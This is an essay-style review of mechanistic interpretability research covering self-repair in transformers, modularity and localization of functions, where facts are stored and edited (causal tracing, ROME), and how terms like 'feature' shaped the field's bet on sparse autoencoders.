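A part of a model can affect the output directly, by writing to the residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what later parts write. Suppose a researcher changes a part's value from *z* to *z′*. Let Y(z, m) be the output score when the part has the value *z* and the later parts have the values *m*, and let m(z) be the values that the later parts take in response to *z*. Then

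Total effect = Y(z′, m(z′)) − Y(z, m(z))

Direct effect = Y(z′, m(z)) − Y(z, m(z))

The total effect of changing one part of a model includes the effect of any resulting changes in later parts. Ordinary ablation measures this total effect. To measure the direct effect, the researcher holds the later parts at their original values. The direct effect is easy to calculate in a transformer because, if the final normalisation is held fixed, a token's score is the sum of each part's contribution in that token's direction.

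The effect of removing a useful part can be smaller than the part's direct contribution, as two small cases show. One would expect the effect to be at least that large, and larger if later parts depended on the one removed.

In the first, the output is max(a, b), with a = b = 1, and removing an input sets it to 0. Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Someone who tested one input at a time would conclude that neither matters. Measuring the direct effect doesn't help, because *b* doesn't respond to the loss of *a*, so the direct effect of *a* is also zero.

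In the second case, a part adds 1 to the output, and a backup adds nothing while the part is working. If a researcher removes the part, the backup adds 0.7, so the output falls from 1 to 0.7 and the total effect is a loss of 0.3. If the researcher removes the part and also holds the backup at zero, the output falls to 0, so the direct effect is a loss of 1. The difference of 0.7 is called self-repair.

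Such a gap doesn't prove that there is a backup, however. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe another way to get the same numbers. Suppose a part adds 1 and a later part, the eraser, responds by subtracting 0.7, so the output is 0.3. Without the first part, the eraser has nothing to respond to and the output is 0. The direct effect is again a loss of 1 and the total effect a loss of 0.3, but nothing has taken over the missing part's work. Removing the later part as well distinguishes the cases:

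| What the researcher removes | Output with max(a, b) | Output with a backup | Output with an eraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| The first part (or *a*) | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| The later part (or *b*) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### How much models compensate

Wang and colleagues found backup heads by accident. When they ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 Small at once, the model's score fell by only 5%. They ran path patching again on the ablated model and found other heads now copying the name to the output. They chose the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. They guessed that these heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them.

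Dropout can't be the whole explanation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout, on 1,209 factual prompts. After one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before. Late MLPs that normally lowered the score of the model's top answer also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of what the ablation removed. Only the attention response resembles the backup in the second case, since the MLPs' response is closer to the eraser.

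Rushing and Nanda then measured individual heads on a million tokens of ordinary text and found self-repair in several families of models. The repair was partial on average and very unreliable. For the same head, the model might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, where removing the head improved the prediction. The 70% from factual prompts, like any single percentage, is therefore a poor guide to what will happen on a particular prompt.

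Some of the compensation happens without another part taking over the work. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so this step scales up whatever is left. If the divisor falls by about 2% and the right token's score was 15, the rescaling adds about 0.3, which would hide most of the loss of a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling accounts for 30% of the compensation. They also found a few neurons in the last MLP layer that acted as erasers and erased less after the ablation. These neurons varied from prompt to prompt, and in the case they examined most closely, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens.

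More recent work suggests that erasing is common even in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures the cosine similarity between what one layer adds to the residual stream and what the next layer adds. The similarity averaged about −0.2 in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, so the second layer partly opposed the first. That average is roughly ten times as far from zero as random directions would typically be. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, which shows that the second layer was responding to the first. The next layer removed nearly everything the previous one had written along some directions, but added about half as much again along others.

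In some pairs of layers, removing the first layer's output shifted the next layer's output in the direction of what was missing. This looks like self-repair, but Patrawala and colleagues warn that it may have a separate cause. Their GPT-2 results support the warning, since they found no systematic correction between its layers even though GPT-2 Small has backup name movers.

These corrections also make it harder to think of a pathway as carrying a signal the way a blood vessel carries blood. Part of what a layer writes to the residual stream may be gone one layer later, so finding a signal at one layer doesn't show that it reaches the output.

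### Removing several parts at once

A researcher can look for hidden routes by ablating parts in groups. Wang and colleagues ablated the most important parts, then measured the direct effects again to see which had grown. A researcher can also ablate several parts together and compare the joint effect with the sum of their separate effects. In the max case, the separate effects add up to 0 and the joint effect is 1, which reveals the redundancy.

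It is hard to know which parts to test together. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and if four heads can each do a job alone, testing groups of three won't reveal that. Choosing candidates by their individual total effects won't work either, because the parts with the best backups look least important. McGrath and colleagues ran into this problem when they planned to automate their ablations. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit searches, because a few parts usually matter so much more than the rest that a search will find them even if it greatly underestimates their effects. The errors are more likely to affect borderline parts.

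Joint ablation can show that a model has a second way to produce an answer, but not that the model was using it before the ablation, which is often what researchers want to know. Each removal may also put the later layers in a state that no real input would produce, and some of their behaviour in that state may be accidental. To limit this, Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation fixed, or patching particular paths instead of whole components.

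A hidden route can still be part of how the model normally works. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, even when no heads have been removed. They suggest that several heads can do the job, and that the first to do it writes a signal to the others that it is done. If so, "backup" describes what these heads do on one kind of sentence rather than their general function. This explanation doesn't fit every head, because induction heads don't seem to have replacements of this kind.

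### When to call something a pathway

Suppose path patching shows that, on a set of prompts, head A affects head B and B affects the answer. A researcher can accurately write, "We found a pathway from A through B to the answer." "We found the mechanism" would also imply that the researcher knows what each head does and that nothing else produces the answer, but the experiment shows neither. "Pathway" is safer because it implies only an ordered chain of influence. A transformer's layers fix part of that order, since a later layer can't affect an earlier one within a single pass.

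The word is safer only if readers don't assume the pathway is the only one. Even in biology, doctors treat some inherited metabolic diseases by diverting material around a blocked step. A language model may already have a detour. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which suggests that facts often have several pathways. It is therefore better to write "a pathway" than "the pathway", and to report both its direct effect and what happened to the answer when the later layers could adjust.

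## Modules and locations in trained networks

"Circuit" and "mechanism" suggest that a network has separate parts, and "neuron" and "circuit" suggest that each function has a location in it. Researchers have tested both ideas on trained networks. In large language models, different kinds of task depend on largely different neurons but often share larger parts, such as whole MLP blocks. Editing a single layer can change what a model says about a fact, but this is weak evidence that the fact was stored there, because editing other layers can work just as well.

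### Decomposition and localization

Biologists were looking for parts and their locations long before transformers existed. In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) call the two steps of this strategy decomposition and localization. In decomposition, a scientist supposes that something the whole system does results from a few simpler operations that interact very little. In localization, the scientist matches each operation to a component that performs it. The component can be spread through the system, as long as it is identifiable.

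Scientists often start by crediting a whole ability to one component. In 1861 Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) describes how Carl Wernicke's work of 1874 led to a more complicated account, in which several areas each handle a part of language.

The strategy is attractive mainly because it makes a problem manageable. Bechtel and Richardson borrow an example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Suppose ten genes have two variants each. If parents pass the genes on independently, a biologist can describe a population with ten numbers, one frequency per gene. If the genes tend to be inherited together, the biologist has to track all 1,024 combinations of variants.

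Scientists don't know in advance whether a system will decompose, so they assume that it does and see how far their predictions miss. This strategy can fail in a system that does have parts if they choose the wrong ones or the wrong level of detail. It fails more seriously if the system is what Bechtel and Richardson call integrated, meaning that what each part does depends heavily on what the others are doing. Studying a part on its own then reveals little about its role in the whole.

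Transformers have some of this integration. Later layers can't feed back to earlier ones within a single pass, but they compensate for missing parts and partly cancel what earlier layers wrote. One reason to expect integration is that parts that stay together long enough can specialise and lose their independence. Bechtel and Richardson also discuss this point, which other philosophers and biologists raised against Simon's argument from stable subassemblies.

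Philosophers disagree about how integrated a system can be before the strategy stops working. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero argue that neuroscience already contains good explanations that violate both assumptions. Bechtel replies to similar critics that parts can interact heavily and still have different functions. His example is the macaque visual system, mapped as 32 areas with roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of those possible. Some areas process colour, and others shape or movement.

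White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, thinks that Bechtel and Richardson overemphasize feedback and should ask instead whether each part follows the same causal laws inside the system as in isolation. This test is useful for networks because researchers can run it. The node in Drori's sparse models that switched from male names to female ones would fail the test.

### Donkey Kong transistors

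Localization often relies on ablation. Bechtel and Richardson repeat a warning from the psychologist Richard Gregory that a resistor isn't a hum-suppressor just because removing it may make a radio hum.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience's methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. Early home computers used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts needed to carry it out. Registers hold the numbers it is working on, and an arithmetic unit adds and subtracts them. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which is made of one-bit adders. These are made of logic gates, and the gates are made of transistors. The chip has 3,510 transistors, all of one physical type, and a simulation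 reproduces the state of every one.

The researchers ran three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining few hundred stopped some games but not others. By the usual logic of a lesion study, some of these would count as Donkey Kong transistors and others as Space Invaders transistors.

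The chip has no transistors dedicated to a single game. Its transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and a transistor looks specific to one game if that game needs its operation and the other two don't. A fourth game might need it too. The lesion results were accurate, but they reflected the researchers' choice of games more than what the transistors do.

Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Interpretability researchers can come closer to this with pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect. But many of the abilities they study, such as social reasoning, are more like a whole game than a single addition. A supposed "social reasoning neuron" could therefore perform a basic operation that isn't specific to social reasoning, just as the "Donkey Kong transistors" performed operations that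 weren't specific to the game.

Jonas and Kording also discuss an algorithm that sorted some of the chip's transistors by how they were connected. It found several groups, including one that controls how three of the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. The groups reflected real structure in the wiring, but finding them didn't bring anyone close to understanding how the processor works.

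### Clusters in the weights

Researchers have looked for groups in the wiring of neural networks too. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and the size of each weight is the strength of a connection. An algorithm divided the neurons into 12 groups, and the team scored the division by

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

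Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the connection strengths of all its neurons. The score is 0 if the groups are disconnected from each other, and about 11 if they are equally large and the strength of a connection doesn't depend on which groups its neurons are in. The team's small fully connected image classifiers scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, and nearly all scored lower afterwards.

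A network could also get a lower score by having a few large weights and many small ones. To rule this out, the team shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the score again. Six large, well-known image classifiers were more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. But a medium-sized one usually wasn't more clustered than its shuffled versions, unless training included both dropout and pruning, which removes the smallest weights. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, a 2020 study using the same kind of measurement, describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

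Filan and colleagues also tested whether clusters come from a division of labour. They trained networks on two small pictures side by side. In one task, both pictures belonged to the same class and the network had to name it. In the other, the classes were usually different and the network had to add their numbers, so it made sense to process each picture separately. Networks trained on the second task were more clustered relative to their shuffled versions, but not in absolute terms, so the link between division of labour and clustering was fairly weak.

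Béna and Goodman found the same from the other direction, since the two halves of their network had to be almost disconnected before they specialised. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) also warns that modularity in graph theory differs importantly from what engineers mean by a modular system. These early measurements are useful mainly as a reason to examine what the parts do, which is the approach most recent studies take.

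### Shared blocks, separate neurons

Whether tasks share parts depends on how large the parts are. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They defined the task's circuit as the parts selected for at least half of the examples.

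When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the parts selected were similar across a task's examples. In the median case, 89% of the parts selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit. But the circuits weren't specific to their tasks, since ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.

The result was reversed for individual neurons, where ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's. But in the median case only 4% of the neurons selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit, so different examples of the same task mostly relied on different neurons.

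Much of this depends on how finely researchers divide the network. Circuits made up of attention heads and MLP blocks overlap because they contain largely the same MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, these blocks are about 4% of the parts but make up as much as 41% of a circuit. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block but different neurons within it. In the terms used earlier, the tasks look neither modular at the level of blocks nor localizable to a small fixed set of neurons.

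The choice of method also mattered. A second way of estimating effects gave a gap of 5.4 points instead of 0.7 for heads and blocks. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between the first method's circuits for two different tasks. A different method is therefore likely to find a different circuit in the same model.

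*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found more order with larger models and many more tasks. The researchers tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), social reasoning and physical reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different human brain network.

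For each task, the team wrote pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated each neuron's effect much as Arora and colleagues did for "is" and "are", and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

Two tasks from the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Ablating one task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in its domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The language neurons were the most selective. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in other domains, and it tended to produce grammatical errors in text that was otherwise well reasoned.

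To test whether tasks in the same domain share neurons only because they share vocabulary, the team looked at GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of social and physical words but can't do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed a division between language and everything else, but not among the three kinds of reasoning.

This is the best evidence so far that something like modules develops in ordinary language models. It is relevant to Woodward's condition because the ablations tested what else changes. But these modules are much looser than the parts of a machine. If overlap is the number of shared neurons divided by the number on either list, an average of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share only about 23% of their neurons. That average also includes pairs of nearly identical tasks, such as sums written in digits and sums written in words.

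Han et al. and Li and Subramani both found that tasks share neurons mainly when they are related, so their results agree more than their titles suggest. But Han et al. ranked neurons for each task as a whole, which can hide differences between examples. For example, a domain could have its own large pool of neurons, with each prompt using a different subset.

It also doesn't follow that the model has a separate system for each domain. Bechtel notes that researchers have damaged single, undivided networks in two ways and found that each kind of damage impaired a different ability. This pattern, called a double dissociation, had been standard evidence for separate processing routes in the brain. Bechtel adds that different parts of those networks still did different work, so the pattern is evidence of some specialisation. The comparison with the brain is partly an assumption, because Han and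 colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested many of their tasks against brain recordings.

Heads may be more specialised than Li and Subramani's results suggest, since MLP blocks dominated many of their circuits. In *Weight Patching* (2026), the most important heads and neurons each had limited overlap across six instruction-following tasks. Restoring the 2,000 neurons found for one task usually led to the largest performance recovery on that task.

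Even a head that several tasks share may not do the same job in each task. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that both the facts a head responds to and the effect of its output on later parts may change with the task. It compares this to brain regions that take part in many tasks but coordinate with different regions in each. A list of shared parts would miss such a change, which would also be a mild case of the integration that Bechtel and Richardson warn about.

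### Experts and localised hardware

Engineers can also build separate parts into a model, such as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The main purpose of this design is to save computation, although the name suggests that each expert handles a subject, such as chemistry or French.

Calling part of a model an "expert" doesn't establish that it specialises in a topic, and the degree of specialisation differs between models. In a 2024 report on the open model Mixtral, Jiang and colleagues at Mistral AI looked for experts that specialised by topic and found little sign of them. The router distributed biology abstracts and philosophy papers among the experts in much the same way. The patterns they found had more to do with syntax, such as the indentation of code. In *OLMoE* (2024), Muennighoff and colleagues found clearer specialisation by subject and vocabulary in a model with 64 smaller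 experts per layer.

Specialisation can also be a goal of training. Han and colleagues report that AlKhamissi and colleagues trained a model's experts to match the brain's division of labour, and that this preserved the model's reasoning performance and made it easier to interpret and steer.

Seet and colleagues want to go further and change the hardware. They argue that clusters of graphics processors encourage tangled models because any part can exchange large amounts of data with any other part almost immediately. Slower, narrower links would force models to do more computation locally, and each node would have to be more capable to compensate. Seet and colleagues cite the brain as a precedent, since doctors can change a patient's behaviour by stimulating a particular region.

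They argue by analogy and don't test their case on a language model. The closest experiment they cite is Brain-Inspired Modular Training, in which Liu and colleagues penalised connections between distant neurons. This made networks more modular and easier to interpret with only a slight loss of performance, but the tasks were small. The neurons' positions were also arbitrary labels in the training program, not physical places.

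Seet and colleagues partly recognise that the brain is an awkward precedent for interpretability. They distinguish controlling a system from understanding it, and brain stimulation is an example of control. Also, even if links between distant parts are slow, one local part could still do several unrelated jobs.

### Three meanings of "stored in"

People often say that a model stores a fact in a certain layer or neuron. They may mean any of three things:

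- **Readable:** someone can recover the fact from that part.
- **Changeable:** changing that part changes the model's answer.
- **Exclusive:** no other part holds the fact.

Anyone can read the owner's date of birth in a passport, and a forger who alters it can change what a border guard believes. But the registry office also has the date, so burning the passport won't erase the date. A photocopy at home is readable too, but altering it won't change what the guard believes.

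Saying that a fact is "stored in" one part of a model suggests that the fact can be read from that part, can be changed there, and is stored nowhere else. Most experiments on language models test whether a fact can be read or changed. Exclusivity is much harder to establish because it is a claim about the rest of the model.

### Tracing and editing a fact

The best-known attempt to locate facts is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). They developed a form of activation patching called causal tracing and applied it to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

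1. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and stored its activations. The model predicted "Seattle".
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely.
3. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one stored activation, and measured how far the right answer recovered.

The effect of an activation *h* is

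P(Seattle, with noise and *h* restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

The effect, averaged over about a thousand facts, was large in late layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model is about to answer there. It was also large in middle layers at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Needle", where the MLPs mattered more than attention. The team concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject.

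To test this, they edited one of those MLPs with a method called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats W₂, the matrix that maps an MLP's neurons back to the residual stream, as a memory that returns a value when given a key. The key *k* is the list of neuron activations at the end of the subject. The team searched for an output v\* that would make the model give a new answer, such as "Paris", and changed the matrix to

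W₂′ = W₂ + (v\* − W₂k)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying this by *k* gives exactly v\*. The matrix *C* records which keys are common in ordinary text, and including it keeps the change small for other subjects. After an edit, the new answer was almost always more likely than the old one, even when the team reworded the prompt.

Causal tracing supports the claim that the restored activation carried enough information to bring back the answer, and that changing this activation changed the output. ROME shows that editing the weights of one layer can change the answer. Neither experiment tested whether any other part of the model held the fact. Meng and colleagues noted a limit of this kind. Editing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its output when asked for a landmark in Seattle, so changing both takes two edits.

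*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2022) claimed to locate facts even more narrowly, in individual neurons. The team studied BERT, an earlier language model that fills in missing words, and used gradients to find the neurons that contributed most to each fact, about four per fact on average. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The neurons therefore affect the answer, but if they were the only place that held the fact, zeroing them should have lowered the probability much more.

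### Editing where the fact isn't

If causal tracing finds the layer where a fact is stored, edits should work best in that layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced many facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, edited the same facts at different layers, and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for that fact and layer.

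The tracing result was almost unrelated to the success of the edit. The choice of layer explained about 95% of the variation in success, because some layers are easier to edit whatever the fact. Adding the tracing result explained almost no more. The team then tried other kinds of edit, including one designed to resemble tracing more closely. In the most favourable case, the tracing result explained about 3 percentage points more of the variation.

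These results show that edits at many layers can change a fact, including layers where causal tracing found little, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was there before. They don't refute causal tracing as a measurement of activations. A likely reason edits work at so many layers is that every layer adds to the same sum, the residual stream, so an editor can make one layer's contribution toward "Paris" large enough to outweigh the others.

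Knowledge neurons had a similar problem. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these", and found neurons for that too. They argue that the neurons capture patterns in how words go together, and that calling these patterns knowledge is an oversimplification. In terms of the three meanings of "stored in", changing those neurons can still change the answer, but the finding casts doubt on whether what changes is a fact.

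### Side effects and stricter tests

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing one fact in a model also updates the facts that depend on it. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, for instance, should also place it in France. ROME and similar methods often failed to update related facts consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without editing any weights, worked better. The editing failures count against the idea that a fact is stored in a single record that the model uses whenever the fact is relevant.

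Some of the early success also came from lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues found that many evaluations fed the model the correct earlier words of the answer as it produced the later ones. When the model had to write the whole answer itself, as it would in normal use, average success fell from 96.8% to 38.5%. After 1,000 edits in a row, current methods failed badly. These results weaken even the claim that a fact can be changed at the edited layer, since many of the changes held only under test conditions.

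Understanding how a model recalls a fact may help researchers choose where to edit it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of choosing which parts to edit. One selected parts by their effect on the output, as causal tracing does. The other selected the MLPs that seemed to look up the fact before later parts pass it on. Edits to these MLPs held up better when the team asked for the fact in a different format, and they had fewer side effects. This qualifies the conclusion from Hase and colleagues, because it suggests that localization can inform editing if it identifies what a part does as well as how much it affects the output. The result doesn't prove that only those MLPs hold the fact, since it may survive in a form that the team's questions didn't reach.

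Work from 2026 makes it less likely that a few neurons hold a fact exclusively. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. On two sets of science questions, Li and Subramani found that few neurons recurred from one question to the next, though different questions call for different facts. They also caution that model editing, including ROME and knowledge neurons, assumes a modularity that the circuits they found mostly lacked.

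To support a claim that only one part of a network stores a fact, a team would have to remove that part and then try hard to recover the fact from what remains. They could reword the question, ask it in reverse, ask about something that follows from the fact, or train a probe on the remaining activations. If any of these recovers the fact, the claim is false. If none does, the claim becomes more credible, but only to the extent that the search was thorough.

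## Effects on research agendas

If a word's connotations can mislead readers, they might also mislead researchers about what to study. This is hard to show, because researchers also use these words for work they would have done anyway. A reasonable test is whether researchers took up a line of work because of a connotation before they had evidence for it, or continued after the evidence went against it. By that test, the borrowed words had some effect. "Feature" probably influenced how researchers measured progress, and "mechanistic" probably influenced which methods they respected. Experimental results and the needs of safety teams explain the largest changes in research direction better than the words do.

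### An inheritance from neuroscience

Sharkey makes the broadest case for an influence. He thinks mechanistic interpretability has always had what Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm, a set of concepts, methods and standards that a scientific field shares, although people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic". His reason is that it took almost everything from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of the mind through networks of simple units.

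AI interpretability inherited concepts from neuroscience, including the idea that networks represent things and that a representation can be spread over many neurons. It also inherited methods such as sparse coding, which describes each signal as a combination of a few elements from a large set. The two fields have similar standards for which findings are worth publishing. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston cell" in 2005, and AI researchers reported a "Donald Trump neuron" in 2021.

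Sharkey divides the field's history into waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people in machine learning doubted that networks contained any interpretable structure, so just finding some was a contribution. That wave ended in a crisis over polysemantic neurons. The second began in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues published their work on superposition and sparse dictionaries became the main tool. By June 2025 Sharkey saw another crisis, in which researchers still had no satisfactory definition of a feature and described representations that span several layers in incompatible ways. He hopes that parameter decomposition, his own team's method, will help start a third wave.

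In Sharkey's history, the word "neuron" suggested more than the evidence supported. Neuroscientists had been reporting cells that respond to mixtures of things since perhaps 1998, under the name "mixed selectivity". AI researchers borrowed the term "neuron" and the hope that each neuron means something, but missed the findings that had already weakened this hope in neuroscience. In a reply to a comment, Sharkey guesses that knowing more neuroscience would have saved the field some time, but not a huge amount.

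A second, more speculative example is that second-wave researchers may have inherited neuroscience's habit of studying activity more than connections. Neuroscientists mostly record the activity of cells and rarely measure the strengths of the connections between them, perhaps because those are so hard to measure. That difficulty doesn't apply to artificial networks, where anyone can read every weight, yet second-wave researchers mostly decomposed activations. But Olah and colleagues had studied weights closely in 2020, and the interference weights found later gave researchers a practical reason to work with activations on one prompt at a time.

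### Disagreements in the comments

Adam Shai questioned how much would change if researchers decomposed weights instead of activations. He copied part of Sharkey's argument for parameter decomposition, replaced "parameter" with "activation", and got an equally plausible argument for what the field was already doing. Sharkey answered that his method keeps most of the second wave's ideas and is meant to solve its problems. Shai's substitution can be used to check any argument of this kind, since an argument that is just as plausible after its key word is swapped hasn't yet shown why the new approach is different.

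A commenter with a background in neuroscience doubted that interpretability had inherited its ideas and methods from that field. Many of the ideas on Sharkey's list seemed to the commenter to date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when AI, psychology and neuroscience overlapped so much that crediting neuroscience alone is a stretch. The commenter added that scientists in nearly every field turn things up or down to see what happens. The commenter also asked what interpretability would look like if computational neuroscience had never existed, and thought that researchers would certainly have come up with ablation anyway. This seems to be the right question, and it weakens Sharkey's case considerably, because a resemblance between two fields shows influence only if the second field would otherwise have done something else.

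Another commenter complained that Sharkey's history left out research on explainable AI and causal discovery, where people had already discussed many of the same problems. If so, the neuroscience framing led researchers to the neuroscience literature when more closely related work was available.

Sharkey accepts that his view is partly subjective, and that the field could well count as pre-paradigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning. Tan (2024), in *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, had already argued that researchers may lack the concepts to understand what they see. The essay includes a joke about someone who studies a physical quantity that rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, and concludes that it must be polysemantic. The quantity is entropy, but the person lacks the theory of thermodynamics needed to recognize it. "Polysemantic" can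 sound like a conclusion about the thing being studied when it only means that the researcher hasn't found what the cases have in common.

### The bet on feature dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best test case, because researchers spent years on them and one of the main teams has explained why it changed its mind. If features are the fundamental units of a network, a complete dictionary of them would let researchers translate anything the network does. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and seven colleagues published in December 2025, describes roughly this hope. The team took up SAEs as a possible way to get an interpretable description of any activation, which would have made much of its other work easier.

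The word "feature" doesn't explain when the boom began, because researchers had already been using it for years. By Sharkey's account, someone had written about superposition by 2016, and Olah and colleagues had linked it to polysemantic neurons by 2018. Little visible progress followed until 2022. Then Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in detail, and several teams showed that dictionary learning, a method from the 1990s, could find readable units in language models. Cammarata now thinks the field misread its evidence for superposition, but he too says researchers fell back on dictionaries because networks looked like tangled knots. Even if he is right about the misreading, researchers were responding to that evidence rather than to the word "feature".

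The word *feature* probably had more influence on how researchers measured success. For much of 2024, the DeepMind team tried to lower the SAE's reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. This goal is natural if a full list of features exists, since a smaller error should then mean that the SAE has captured more of the list. Without that belief, the value of a smaller error is unclear. The team now writes that it didn't know how to interpret an error that was lower but still above zero. It feels that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's influential SAE paper of October 2023, it learned little about whether the original hope was realistic.

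One popular score made matters worse. Researchers replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, measured the model's loss, and compared it with the loss when they set the activations to zero:

Loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 when intact, 12.0 with its activations replaced by zeros, and 2.3 with them replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE recovers 97% of the loss, but the 0.3 increase means that the model gives the correct token about 26% less probability on average.

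Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed the more demanding comparison of estimating how much computation it would take to train a model that predicts as badly as one with an SAE inserted. By his estimate, inserting one of the best SAEs at a single layer usually made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Studying circuits would require SAEs at many layers, which could make the model's predictions even worse. Leo Gao basically agreed, and added that the "loss recovered" metric gives misleadingly big numbers. Nanda replied that nobody knew how to judge the quality of an SAE, and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

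So there was already evidence against the hope of a faithful translation while investment was still growing. Nanda's reply was a testable prediction, which his team went on to test, though one could also read it as attachment to a favourite idea.

### What the negative results showed

In early 2025 the DeepMind team published negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks, meaning practical uses outside interpretability. One experiment compared an ordinary probe, which can use every number in a layer, with a sparse SAE probe, which uses only a few dictionary entries. The SAE probe generally did not do better on unfamiliar kinds of input. If its entries matched concepts that the network uses, it should have done better, because it would depend less on accidents of its training data. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, or making a model lose particular knowledge.

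The team then cut back its SAE research. It still thought the technique had some use, but not enough to justify the resources the field was putting into it. SAEs had been good at finding things that nobody was looking for. For example, researchers studying hallucination found entries that respond to people or things according to whether the model knows facts about them. By strengthening these entries, they could make the model invent an answer when it would normally say it didn't know, or say it didn't know when it would normally answer. The team now recommends that researchers who already know what they are looking for build a dataset for that purpose instead of using an SAE.

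From *Towards Monosemanticity* to this decision took about a year and a half, which is quick for a research programme with so many people. Sharkey describes the negative results as the straw that broke the camel's back. Other teams continued working on SAEs, but mostly for uses that the results hadn't ruled out. In June 2026 Der, Kamath and Thompson, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, still called SAEs "a valuable tool". This pattern fits better with researchers keeping a tool where it worked than with a word keeping the work going after the evidence had turned against it.

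### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

By December 2025 the same team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now chooses problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, and checks its progress on "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal involving future ones.

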